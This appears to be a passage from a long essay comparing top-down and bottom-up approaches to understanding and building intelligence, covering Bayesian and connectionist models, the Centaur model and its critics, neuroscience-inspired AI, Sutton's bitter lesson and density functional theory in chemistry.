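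The likelihood also depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then asks the computer whether they fit, four yeses are equally probable under both hypotheses, and the factor of 4,800 disappears. People should then generalize more broadly. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers, and even infants, behave as predicted, generalizing a new word or hidden property more narrowly when someone has deliberately drawn the examples from the things that have it. This effect would have been hard to predict, or to think of testing, by starting from neurons.

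### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two opposing articles on how to model the mind. Griffiths and colleagues argue for starting with the problem and then testing different kinds of mental representation. In one experiment, people learned that a few animals, such as horses, cows and dolphins, had some property, and judged whether all mammals had it. A model that arranged the animals in a family tree matched people's answers better than one that placed them on a two-dimensional map. When the questions were about artifacts found near American cities, the map did better. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing how neurons store trees or maps.

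In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) defend connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units and learned connections. They regard the structures in Bayesian models as "occasionally useful but often misleading" abstractions, with no real basis in the processes that produce thought. Their alternative is emergence, in which a large system shows patterns that its individual parts don't. For example, Timothy Rogers and McClelland trained a network on facts such as what a canary can do, without giving it a tree of categories. As it learned, its internal activity first distinguished plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. Children also tend to learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. A tree can describe what the network learned, even though no part of the network is a tree.

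Griffiths and colleagues reply with the example of a child who believes that dolphins are fish. When an adult tells her that they are mammals, she immediately changes her expectations about them. A learner with an explicit tree of categories can make this change by moving one branch, whereas the neural networks of the time needed many rounds of gradual training. This argument was good in 2010 but is much weaker now, because large language models are neural networks that routinely use a new fact from a single sentence. They still learn from far more text than any child hears, so the Bayesian point about learning from a few examples has held up better.

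The two sides have since moved closer. In *The Emergent Mind* (October 2025), McClelland and Gaurav Suri still hold that thought arises from interactions among neurons. According to Kirkus Reviews, they compare the mind to a flowing river that isn't located in any one part. Griffiths's *The Laws of Thought*, which American Scientist reviewed in *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), gives neural networks a place alongside logic and probability. A neural network could carry out approximately Bayesian inference, in which case both articles would be partly right. They would still differ on whether the tree is real or only a convenient summary.

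### Can these models fit anything?

Bayesian modelers choose the hypotheses, the priors and the account of how the data arose. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that these choices let modelers explain almost any behavior after the fact. If people seem irrational, the modeler can change the prior until the behavior looks optimal. In the number game, a modeler who found that people did guess "powers of two except 32" could raise that hypothesis's prior.

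Defenders reply that Bayes' rule is a language for stating theories, and that one should test the theories. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the approach doesn't commit anyone to a particular representation. A specific model does, and it can lose to another, as the map lost to the tree for animals. Modelers can also measure the prior instead of choosing it. In 2006 Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, a film's total earnings from its earnings so far. They took the priors from real records of films, lifespans and so on, and people's typical guesses were close to the Bayesian answers on most questions. People did badly on the reigns of pharaohs, apparently because they overestimated how long pharaohs usually ruled.

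The objection is right about the framework, which no experiment could refute. It is also a strong objection to models whose priors don't come from outside the experiment, but it has less force against the others. The number game is in between, because the modeler decides which rules count as natural but arithmetic determines the size of each rule's set.

### Centaur

Centaur comes closer than any earlier model to Newell's single program for many tasks, at least in the range of behavior it predicts. Binz, Akata and colleagues, including Griffiths, describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They froze Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and added parameters equal to 0.15% of its size. They trained these parameters to predict each person's next choice in Psych-101, a dataset that describes 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English, with 10.7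 million choices by about 60,000 people. Training took about five days on one processor.

The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for each task and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means calculated from the paper's scores.) Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted choices well in a task about magic carpets after training on a version about spaceships, and it predicted choices in logical reasoning tasks better than Llama, although the team had left such tasks out of the training data.

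However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. In some games, one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds switch halfway through. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of a player's moves, but a simulated player that follows it never adapts to the switch. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a game like this. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when playing by itself it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's scores and exploration on the same task were human-like. The two groups used different measures, so both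 results could be correct, but a good simulation of a person should pass both tests.

Critics also suspected that Centaur was using shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for the four tasks on which it did best with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models. On two of the tasks, it did so even when the prompt contained only the earlier choices. But it did better with the full prompt, so it was using some of the other information.

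Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same data. In more than two dozen experiments, they replaced the stimuli and feedback people had received with placeholders. This removed about 76% of what the models had learned, and their performance fell below chance. A history of choices alone therefore can't explain how well such models do. The models may not need the instructions much, because the description of each trial already shows how the task works.

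Oh and Gobet also found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On experiments outside the training set, only three of their 14 models beat the best model that had not been trained on human choices. Centaur seems to transfer somewhat better. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that Centaur's extra training improved its predictions on new tasks, although the effect was fairly small. They also found that the usual training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting what people do.

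Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle whether Centaur explains anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and his colleagues object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. In one of their tests it recalled 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Orr and colleagues ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur had predicted badly. The fault could have been in the training data, the method or any of 70 billion parameters, and no theory of the mind would have been refuted. Bad predictions from an ACT-R model would at least count against a particular claim about memory or control.

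This criticism seems right, but Centaur can still help people who want explanations. Oh and Gobet suggest using such models to estimate how much of people's behavior is predictable, which shows how much of that predictable behavior a theory still fails to capture. Binz's team had already tried something similar. In their example, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, so the team looked at the cases that only Centaur got right. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model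 fitted the data as well as Centaur and is short enough for a psychologist to read and test.

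## Two other positions: working from both ends, and training without a theory

Many researchers don't commit to either approach alone. Some work from both ends at once, and others, mostly in AI, train large systems without waiting for a theory of intelligence.

### Theories that correct each other

Patricia Churchland used the term "co-evolution" for the joint development of psychology and neuroscience, and she took the idea further with the computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. Neuroscientists use a theory of what the mind does to decide what to look for. Their findings then rule out some versions of the theory, and the remaining versions suggest new experiments.

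Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski (1988), in *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, expect either approach to fail on its own. Some properties belong to networks and not to single cells, so knowing every detail of every neuron wouldn't be enough. Starting from the task wouldn't be enough either, because too many programs could do it. They call the space of possible computations "consummately vast" and doubt that psychological data can narrow it to a manageable size. Asking what a good engineer would do doesn't help much, because evolution had to modify whatever brain was already there.

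The speed of neurons is a simple example of a fact that can rule out a theory of how people think. Suppose someone recognizes a picture in half a second, and each neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond to its inputs. The brain then has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. A program that needs a million steps in a row can't be how people recognize pictures, however well its answers match theirs.

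Research on hearing shows how psychology and neuroscience can inform each other. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how the human brain could use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibers of different lengths, which delay them by different amounts, and each cell in a row fires most when its two signals arrive together. The most active cell then indicates where the sound came from. Forty years later Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found very nearly this arrangement in the barn owl. Recordings from gerbils and other small mammals have since supported a different scheme, in which direction depends on the balance of activity between two large groups of cells. Jeffress's theory gave neuroscientists a specific mechanism to look for, and they found that it holds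 for owls but perhaps not for mammals, including humans.

In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) use the owl to answer neuroscientists who want to start from the hardware. They doubt that anyone would measure the lengths of those fibers without already having in mind a problem that the lengths might solve.

The term "co-evolution" is slightly ambiguous, though. McCauley (1996), in *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, finds that Churchland and her collaborators use it for three different outcomes. Neuroscience might come to explain psychology's theories, it might replace them, or both sciences might survive as partly independent ways of explaining the same behavior. Someone who expects neuroscience to replace psychology still holds the bottom-up position, even if they are willing to wait for that to happen. McCauley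 prefers the outcome in which both survive, and that is what happened with the owl. The fibers explain how it locates a mouse, and the difference in arrival times explains why such fibers are useful.

### Models that have to do the task

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, make this general idea a requirement for models. They plot biological fidelity (how closely a model follows real neurons) on the horizontal axis and cognitive fidelity (how well it captures what the mind does) on the vertical axis. Blue Brain's simulated tissue would go at the lower right and an ACT-R model at the upper left. The goal is a model at the upper right, which has both kinds of fidelity. Researchers can start from either side, but the model must eventually perform the task it explains, as Newell had demanded.

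Face recognition shows why they insist on this. Researchers using brain imaging found regions that respond mainly to faces, first in people and then in monkeys. Electrode recordings showed that the monkeys' regions are full of cells that respond most strongly to faces, and that cells in the frontmost region respond to a particular individual from many angles. In 2018 researchers still had no agreed account of how the cells do this. A researcher could predict a region's activity from labels that people had attached to the pictures, such as "face" or "house". Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this an oracle model, because the labels supply information that the brain, or any model that performs the task, has to work out from the image.

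Their best evidence comes from deep convolutional networks that engineers had trained to name the objects in photographs. In both people and monkeys, the later layers of these networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, better than other models of the time did. Of the many models that researchers compared, those trained to classify objects did best. Training on this task had improved the networks' fit to the brain, although the engineers weren't trying to model one.

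That result looks less decisive now. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) cites a large comparison in which networks with very different designs and training goals predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well. So a model can do the task and predict the recordings without using the brain's method. Crick complained that several theories can fit the same behavior, and the same problem now arises even when researchers have recordings from inside the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also concede that nobody has a definitive way to measure either kind of fidelity. Their condition is good for rejecting models, but it doesn't identify a single best one.

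### Copying the algorithm and leaving out the hardware

One can also work from both ends to build something. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former game designer with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, was about to co-found the AI company DeepMind. Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) reports his plan, which he called systems-level neuroscience. He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses, such as whatever takes it from seeing an image to having the concept of a city, and then implement them in whatever form suited silicon. He wasn't interested in copying spikes, synapses or brain chemistry. He thought AGI was at least 50 years away by the copying approach, in which he included Blue Brain.

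The 50 years aren't up until 2060, but so far he has been right about the simulations. His own plan is harder to judge. His example of a promising brain-inspired program was HMAX, a vision system from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT. It alternates layers that detect features with layers that ignore exactly where the features are, as the visual cortex seems to. Two years after his prediction, a convolutional network called AlexNet cut the error rate in a major image-recognition contest to about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet kept the general structure of alternating layers, but it learned its features through training.

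In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes (2020) explains why an outline might be enough. Evolution can use any physical effect that happens to help, so working out how a circuit operates can be hopeless. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to wire a chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit needed only 37 logic gates, but it exploited stray electrical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about thirty neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion controls part of the stomach. Researchers have known its wiring for decades but still can't fully explain how it works.

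But that circuit produces a rhythm, which a programmer can produce in one line of code. Byrnes generalizes that a useful circuit must exploit some regularity in the animal's world, so people should be able to work out what it does and write a program that does the same. He also says that human intelligence should be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm, but he is comparing different tasks. Human intelligence is a list of known abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, whereas understanding the whole worm would mean knowing what every detail is for, including one that helps in a situation that arises once in five generations.

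The rhythm is a slightly misleading example, because the crab's circuit also keeps working across a wide range of temperatures and while its cells replace their own molecules, which one line of code can't do. "The useful part" can therefore be larger than it looks. Byrnes accepts that some useful things may have no short description. An instinct could help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, and evolution would keep it without any tidy reason. He expects this mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, older regions that he associates with instincts. He is more confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, because he thinks it is a fairly uniform learning machine. His argument therefore depends on that claim, which Marcus and colleagues dispute.

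### Units that may not match

To correct each other, neuroscientists and psychologists need to be able to tell when they are talking about the same thing. In 2005, David Poeppel and David Embick argued that in the study of language the two groups often can't. They wrote that the "formal structures of linguistics and neurophysiology are disjoint", as quoted in a letter to the journal Inference.

Poeppel and Embick described two difficulties. The first, the granularity mismatch problem, is that linguists work with fine distinctions, such as the difference between a phoneme (a single speech sound) and a morpheme (the smallest meaningful piece of a word), while brain-imaging researchers may only ask where "syntax" happens. Better instruments and experiments could reduce this mismatch. The second, ontological incommensurability, is that the basic units may be of different kinds. Many linguists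 think that people build sentences by repeatedly applying Merge, an operation that joins two items into a phrase. Neuroscientists work with neurons, columns and oscillations, none of which looks like Merge. The parking studies raise the same question, because it isn't obvious what in the hippocampus would count as one episode.

Poeppel doesn't conclude that the two sciences should separate. Poeppel and Adolfi distinguish mapping where in the brain something happens from the harder job of matching a step in a cognitive theory with something neurons do. They also point out that chemistry and physics once had units that didn't fit together, and that physicists had to change their ideas before the two fields were unified.

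There has been some success with speech sounds. In 2014 Nima Mesgarani, Edward Chang and colleagues recorded from the surface of the auditory cortex in six epilepsy patients who were listening to sentences. Most recording sites responded to a group of phonemes that shared a feature, rather than to a single phoneme. One such group was the sounds people make by blocking the air and releasing it (p, t, k, b, d and g). Linguists had proposed features of this kind decades earlier, so the two sciences did have matching units here, though these were smaller than the phoneme. Sentences are harder. *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, still describes linguists' symbolic theories as difficult to map onto neural activity, partly because of the limits of recording techniques. The objection seems to get stronger as one moves from perception toward thought, and general intelligence mostly involves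 thought.

### The bitter lesson

AI researchers didn't wait for any of this. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), describes a pattern in 70 years of their work. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that makes better use of computing power overtakes theirs.

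Sutton's explanation is that researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, but computation keeps getting cheaper. If a given budget buys twice as much every two years, it buys about a thousand times as much after twenty. A person's insight into chess doesn't improve at that rate, whereas search (trying out many possibilities) and learning can make use of almost any amount of computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those methods with even less built-in knowledge.

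Go fits well as an example, but chess fits less well. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions, but its makers had also designed thousands of features for judging them, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. DeepMind's AlphaGo started by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

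Vision provides a more informative test. Convolutional networks have built into them the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. In 2020 researchers at Google tried a network without it. This network did worse than convolutional ones after training on about 1.3 million images, but slightly better after training on 300 million. This is what Sutton would predict, but it also shows that built-in knowledge is valuable when data are scarce. Children learn from far less data than AI systems do, so the bitter lesson could be right about engineering while human intelligence still depends on a lot of built-in structure.

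Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe how minds deal with space or objects, and should build only the methods that can discover such things. This directly challenges top-down research, most of which looks for simple descriptions of this kind. His view still leaves room for theory, because someone has to explain how the learning works.

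Large language models are an awkward case for Sutton because they are the most famous product of scale but learn largely from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### Explaining the recipe

If the contents of a trained system are too complex to describe, one could try to explain the process that produced them. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed treating the brain as a system that optimizes many goals, which differ between regions and change as the brain develops. In 2019 Blake Richards and a large group of colleagues turned this approach into a program for neuroscience. People who build a neural network choose its objective, learning rule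 and architecture, but don't design its computations. Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should look for the same three things in the brain.

The objective is a number that measures how well the network is doing. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. The learning rule changes the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that the objective improves. The usual rule is gradient descent:

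w_new = w − η ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, w is a weight, and η sets the size of each step. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5 outputs 1 when given an input of 2. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4 and the derivative is −8. With η at 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Training repeats this step for every weight on many examples.

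Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that we understand how to train a neural network better than we understand how the trained network works. A program that trains a network to recognize objects can take fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to follow it. The trained network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect all of them, nobody in 2019 could explain how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

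They think this is because some abilities can't be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instruction books. Everyday knowledge is probably even harder to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. These facts can't be derived from any principle, so a complete description of a mind would have to include them.

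The instructions for building a brain, by contrast, have to be fairly short. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit for the human genome at 6 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, so even if the genome did nothing else, it would hold at most one bit for about every 170,000 synapses. That is too little to specify each connection, so most of the detail must come from general rules of growth, chance and experience. They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

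Learning may not be the main thing to study, even if the arithmetic is right. A foal walks within hours of birth, and spiders build webs without being taught. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals rely much more on innate wiring than this comparison with artificial networks suggests. A short genome can still contain rules that produce elaborate wiring, and natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to find good ones. If Zador is right, much of what we wanted to explain is already in the "architecture" part of the recipe.

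The recipe also leaves out how the learned algorithm works, which psychologists want to know. Suppose the driver's brain learned to keep useful facts ready. That objective would explain why the latest parking space comes to mind most easily, and the explanation is very close to Anderson's account of forgetting. In Marr's terms, the objective belongs to the computational theory. It doesn't explain how the driver picks Wednesday's space out of a dozen similar ones, which is a question about the algorithm. Richards and colleagues would explain how such an algorithm came to exist, but they might never be able to write it down, and if Lillicrap and Kording are right, nobody will be able to in many cases.

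Knowing the recipe isn't enough to predict what it will produce, either. Engineers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error will fall as they add data and computation, but they learn which new abilities come with the lower error mostly by training the model and testing it. A biologist who knew only the recipe for a brain would be in the same position, but couldn't rerun it with one ingredient changed.

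### Where the methods of AI came from

The history of AI should contain many methods that came from studying brains or minds if neuroscience and cognitive science are necessary for building intelligence, and few if intelligence can be built without being explained.

The first artificial neurons came from neuroscience. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such devices could carry out logical operations. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of digital computers cites only their paper. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that connections in the brain get stronger with use. His idea influenced Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a machine that learned by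 adjusting its weights. McCulloch and Pitts's idea was productive even though real nervous systems turned out to be nothing like their networks, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* recounts.

Backpropagation, which calculates the derivatives for every weight in a deep network, came from calculus and not directly from neuroscience. Some of the people who popularized it in 1986 were psychologists who wanted to model thought, so cognitive science deserves some of the credit. Researchers still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

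Convolutional networks have the clearest biological ancestry. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found cells that respond to edges at particular places and others that keep responding when the edge shifts slightly. They proposed that the second kind combines inputs from the first. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained a similar one with backpropagation. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. This is an engineering choice, since a brain can't copy weights from one place to another.

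Reinforcement learning came from psychology. Psychologists had found that animals learn when a reward is better or worse than expected, and Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this idea to predictions that unfold over time. Their learning signal is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

In this equation, r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward that the learner expects from a situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 shortly after a light comes on, and γ is 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the unpredictable light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 when the light comes on. When the juice arrives as expected, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice arrives, δ is −1.

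Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in the dopamine cells of monkeys. The cells fired in a burst for unexpected juice, later fired for the light instead, and paused when the expected juice didn't come. In the mid-1990s Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Sejnowski recognized the pattern as the learning signal from the equation. Psychologists supplied the idea, computer scientists made it precise, and neuroscientists used it to interpret recordings they already had. This is probably the best example of co-evolution in the subject, and much of it happened within AI.

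The exchange has continued since then. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved a reinforcement learning program by having it predict the whole range of possible rewards rather than only their average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues found signs of the same kind of prediction in mice, whose dopamine cells differ in how optimistic their predictions are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications*, Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore say that AI is defining new research directions for neuroscience.

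Attention, the central operation in large language models, came from engineers. Early neural translation programs squeezed a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 translation researchers let the program look back at all the original words each time it produced a new one. The program scores each original word for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. With three words and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the usual formula gives the first word a weight of about 79% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A 2017 design called the transformer kept attention and dropped most of the other machinery.

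*The promise of NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay, adds that neuroscientists had put something like attention into a model of vision in 1998, but the translation researchers took nothing from it. The transformer also dropped recurrence, the feedback loops that are found throughout the brain and that earlier language networks relied on. Neuroscientists became interested in transformers afterward. In 2021 cognitive scientists reported that transformers could predict nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of people processing language, and others have since suggested ways that brain cells might compute attention, though nobody has shown that they do. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalyzed the recordings from the 2021 study. When they divided the data for testing in the usual way, a feature that reflected only how close together in time the recordings were predicted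 them better than the language models did.

The essay's other case is the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for tracking something with noisy measurements. It predicts a spacecraft's position, then combines the prediction with a measurement, weighting each by its reliability. If the measurement's error variance is half the prediction's, the estimate moves two thirds of the way from the prediction to the measurement. NASA engineers adopted the filter for navigating to the Moon. In 1995 cognitive scientists found that it also described how people track their hands in the dark, and in 2007 researchers proposed a neural circuit for it.

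### Gershman against Hassabis

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that a better understanding of brains could be vital to building intelligent machines. In a companion article, *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) give two reasons. Neuroscience can inspire new algorithms, such as the experience replay used in DeepMind's Atari-playing program. It can also validate existing ones, because finding an algorithm in the brain suggests that engineers are on the right path.

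The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman draws a different conclusion from the same history. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), he finds that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly flowed the other way. Engineers find something that works, and it often turns out to be a good model of the brain. He thinks the structure of a problem constrains an algorithm more than biology does.

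The history above supports Hassabis on the early period and Gershman on the recent one. Artificial neurons and convolutional layers came from neuroscience, and reinforcement learning came from psychology, but the research behind all of them was done by the early 1970s. Attention and the transformer drew very little on either science. Even the early ideas were rough, and they worked only after engineers changed them considerably.

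The two sides differ less about validation. Gershman also recommends looking for convergence, where engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain. This is sensible, but the evidence has to be specific. The dopamine recordings are strong evidence because the equation predicts a burst, a shift and a pause, each at a particular moment. A network's general ability to predict brain activity is much weaker evidence, because many different networks have it.

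### What the systems of 2026 show

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems could hold conversations, write software and prove new mathematical theorems. That covers a good part of what Byrnes had listed as human intelligence.

AI has come this far without anyone first explaining general intelligence, either from the brain up or from cognition down. Anyone who said that AI would stall until neuroscientists understood the cortex, or until psychologists had a theory of thought, was wrong. Byrnes was right that building would be easier than understanding, but he expected the builders to borrow the brain's algorithms, and they mostly didn't. Sutton's view has held up best, although much of the training data was written human thought.

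None of this shows that people become intelligent in the same way. A plane flies without flapping, so a working plane doesn't explain how a pigeon flies. The AI systems haven't been explained yet either. Their makers know the objective, the learning rule and the architecture, and interpretability researchers can follow parts of what happens inside, but this is far from enough to explain how a system writes a working program.

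Researchers can use the new systems to test whether a training recipe explains human learning, by giving a model roughly the input a child gets. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter by the early teens. In the first year, the best entry beat some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests, which focused heavily on grammar. Its advantage came largely from changes to the architecture. Many teams tried to imitate childhood learning by ordering the material from simple to difficult, but that mostly didn't help. The best entry's performance gives some support to explaining language learning by its training recipe, but grammar tests provide little evidence about whether the same recipe could produce general intelligence.

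## How much of biology can be derived from quantum physics

Critics of the bottom-up approach often compare it to deriving biology from quantum physics. Hardly anyone disputes that living things consist of atoms and that quantum physics describes how atoms behave, but no biologist has derived the existence of beetles from the equations of quantum physics.

The idea that life runs on ordinary chemistry gained some new support in 2026. *This synthetic cell is a 'meaningful' step towards building life from scratch* (Henderson, 2026) describes SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living chemicals. SpudCell grows, copies its genome, divides and repeats the cycle. Adamala said these functions "do not need a mysterious magical spark". But the teams didn't derive SpudCell from physics. They already knew that cells have genomes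 and membranes, because biologists had spent well over a century taking cells apart.

### Dirac's claim and the exponential wall

In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that physicists knew all the laws behind the whole of chemistry. The only difficulty, he said, was that applying them exactly led to equations much too complicated to solve. People tend to forget that he therefore recommended looking for good approximations.

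The equations are hard to solve because the description of a quantum system can grow exponentially with the number of particles. Ten coins lying on a table can be described with ten facts, one for each coin. Ten quantum particles with two states each, up and down, can be in a combination of all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements, and a full description has a separate number for each arrangement. For N particles, it takes up to 2^N numbers. With 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the 300 particles are independent of one another, however, 600 numbers are enough, two for each particle.

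Electrons in a molecule repel one another, so they are not independent, and the wave function has to describe them all together. The quantity of numbers needed to specify it grows exponentially with the number of electrons, a problem that Kohn (1999), in his Nobel lecture *Electronic structure of matter*, calls an "exponential wall". Each electron has three coordinates, and even a rough version of the wave function needs at least three numbers per coordinate, so N electrons need about 3^(3N). Six electrons take roughly 400 million numbers, which was close to the limit of the computers Kohn had in mind. A hundred electrons take about 10¹⁴³ (Kohn gives 10¹⁵⁰, a slip that doesn't affect the argument). A computer a thousand times more powerful would handle about two more electrons.

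Dirac's program of deriving chemistry from quantum physics works well for very small molecules. A hydrogen molecule has two electrons, and pulling its atoms apart takes 4.75 electronvolts. The first quantum calculation, in 1927, gave 3.14. In 1933, Hubert James and Albert Coolidge got 4.70 using a wave function with 13 adjustable numbers. They chose the values that made the calculated energy as low as possible, as the theory requires, and didn't fit them to the measurement.

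Kohn doubted that the same method makes sense for large systems. He argued that the wave function of more than about a thousand electrons is not "a legitimate scientific concept", because nobody could calculate it accurately or write it down. If a calculated wave function for one small molecule matches the true one to 99%, the match falls to about 37% for a hundred separate copies of the molecule, and to below 0.01% for a thousand. But Kohn also pointed out that some wave functions that match the true one very poorly still give very accurate energies. This helps chemists, who rarely want the whole wave function.

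### Going round the wall

Kohn's own solution, density functional theory, replaces the many-electron wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space. In 1964 he and Pierre Hohenberg proved that this density determines everything else about a molecule in its lowest-energy state. The density depends on three coordinates, however many electrons the molecule has.

A year later Kohn and Lu Sham made this usable by splitting the energy into four parts:

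E = T + V + U + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the ordinary electrical repulsion within the cloud of charge. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else. The chemist guesses a density, works out the forces it implies, solves a separate equation for each imaginary electron, and adds up the results to get a new density, repeating these steps until the density stops changing. Doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computing time by roughly four to eight, whereas in the older method each extra electron multiplied the size of the problem by 27. By the time of Kohn's lecture, the newer method had raised the practical limit from about ten atoms to hundreds or even a thousand.

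But nobody knows the exact formula for E_xc. The simplest approximation treats each point in the molecule as if it were inside a uniform gas of electrons. It predicts bond lengths to within about 1%, but its binding energies are off by 10 to 20%. Later approximations are much better, partly because Axel Becke tuned some of their constants to the known energies of a standard set of small molecules. So some of the best approximations use a few numbers from chemistry. Kohn also listed things the theory handled poorly, including the energy barriers that determine how fast reactions go and the weak attractions between separate molecules, both of which are important in cells. Chemists have since developed corrections for the weak attractions, often with more fitted constants.

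### Does physics give molecules their shapes?

Almost all of these calculations begin with the nuclei fixed in positions that the chemist has estimated. The computer then refines those positions.

In the 1970s the theoretical chemist Guy Woolley pointed out that the full quantum equation for an isolated molecule includes only its particles, with their masses and charges, and not how its atoms are arranged. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether, a propellant gas used in spray cans, both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, so they have exactly the same equation. The equation also doesn't favor any direction in space, so its lowest-energy solution typically looks the same from every side, whereas chemists draw molecules with definite shapes. The philosopher Robin Hendry concludes that a molecule's structure is something new that the physics of its parts doesn't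 determine.

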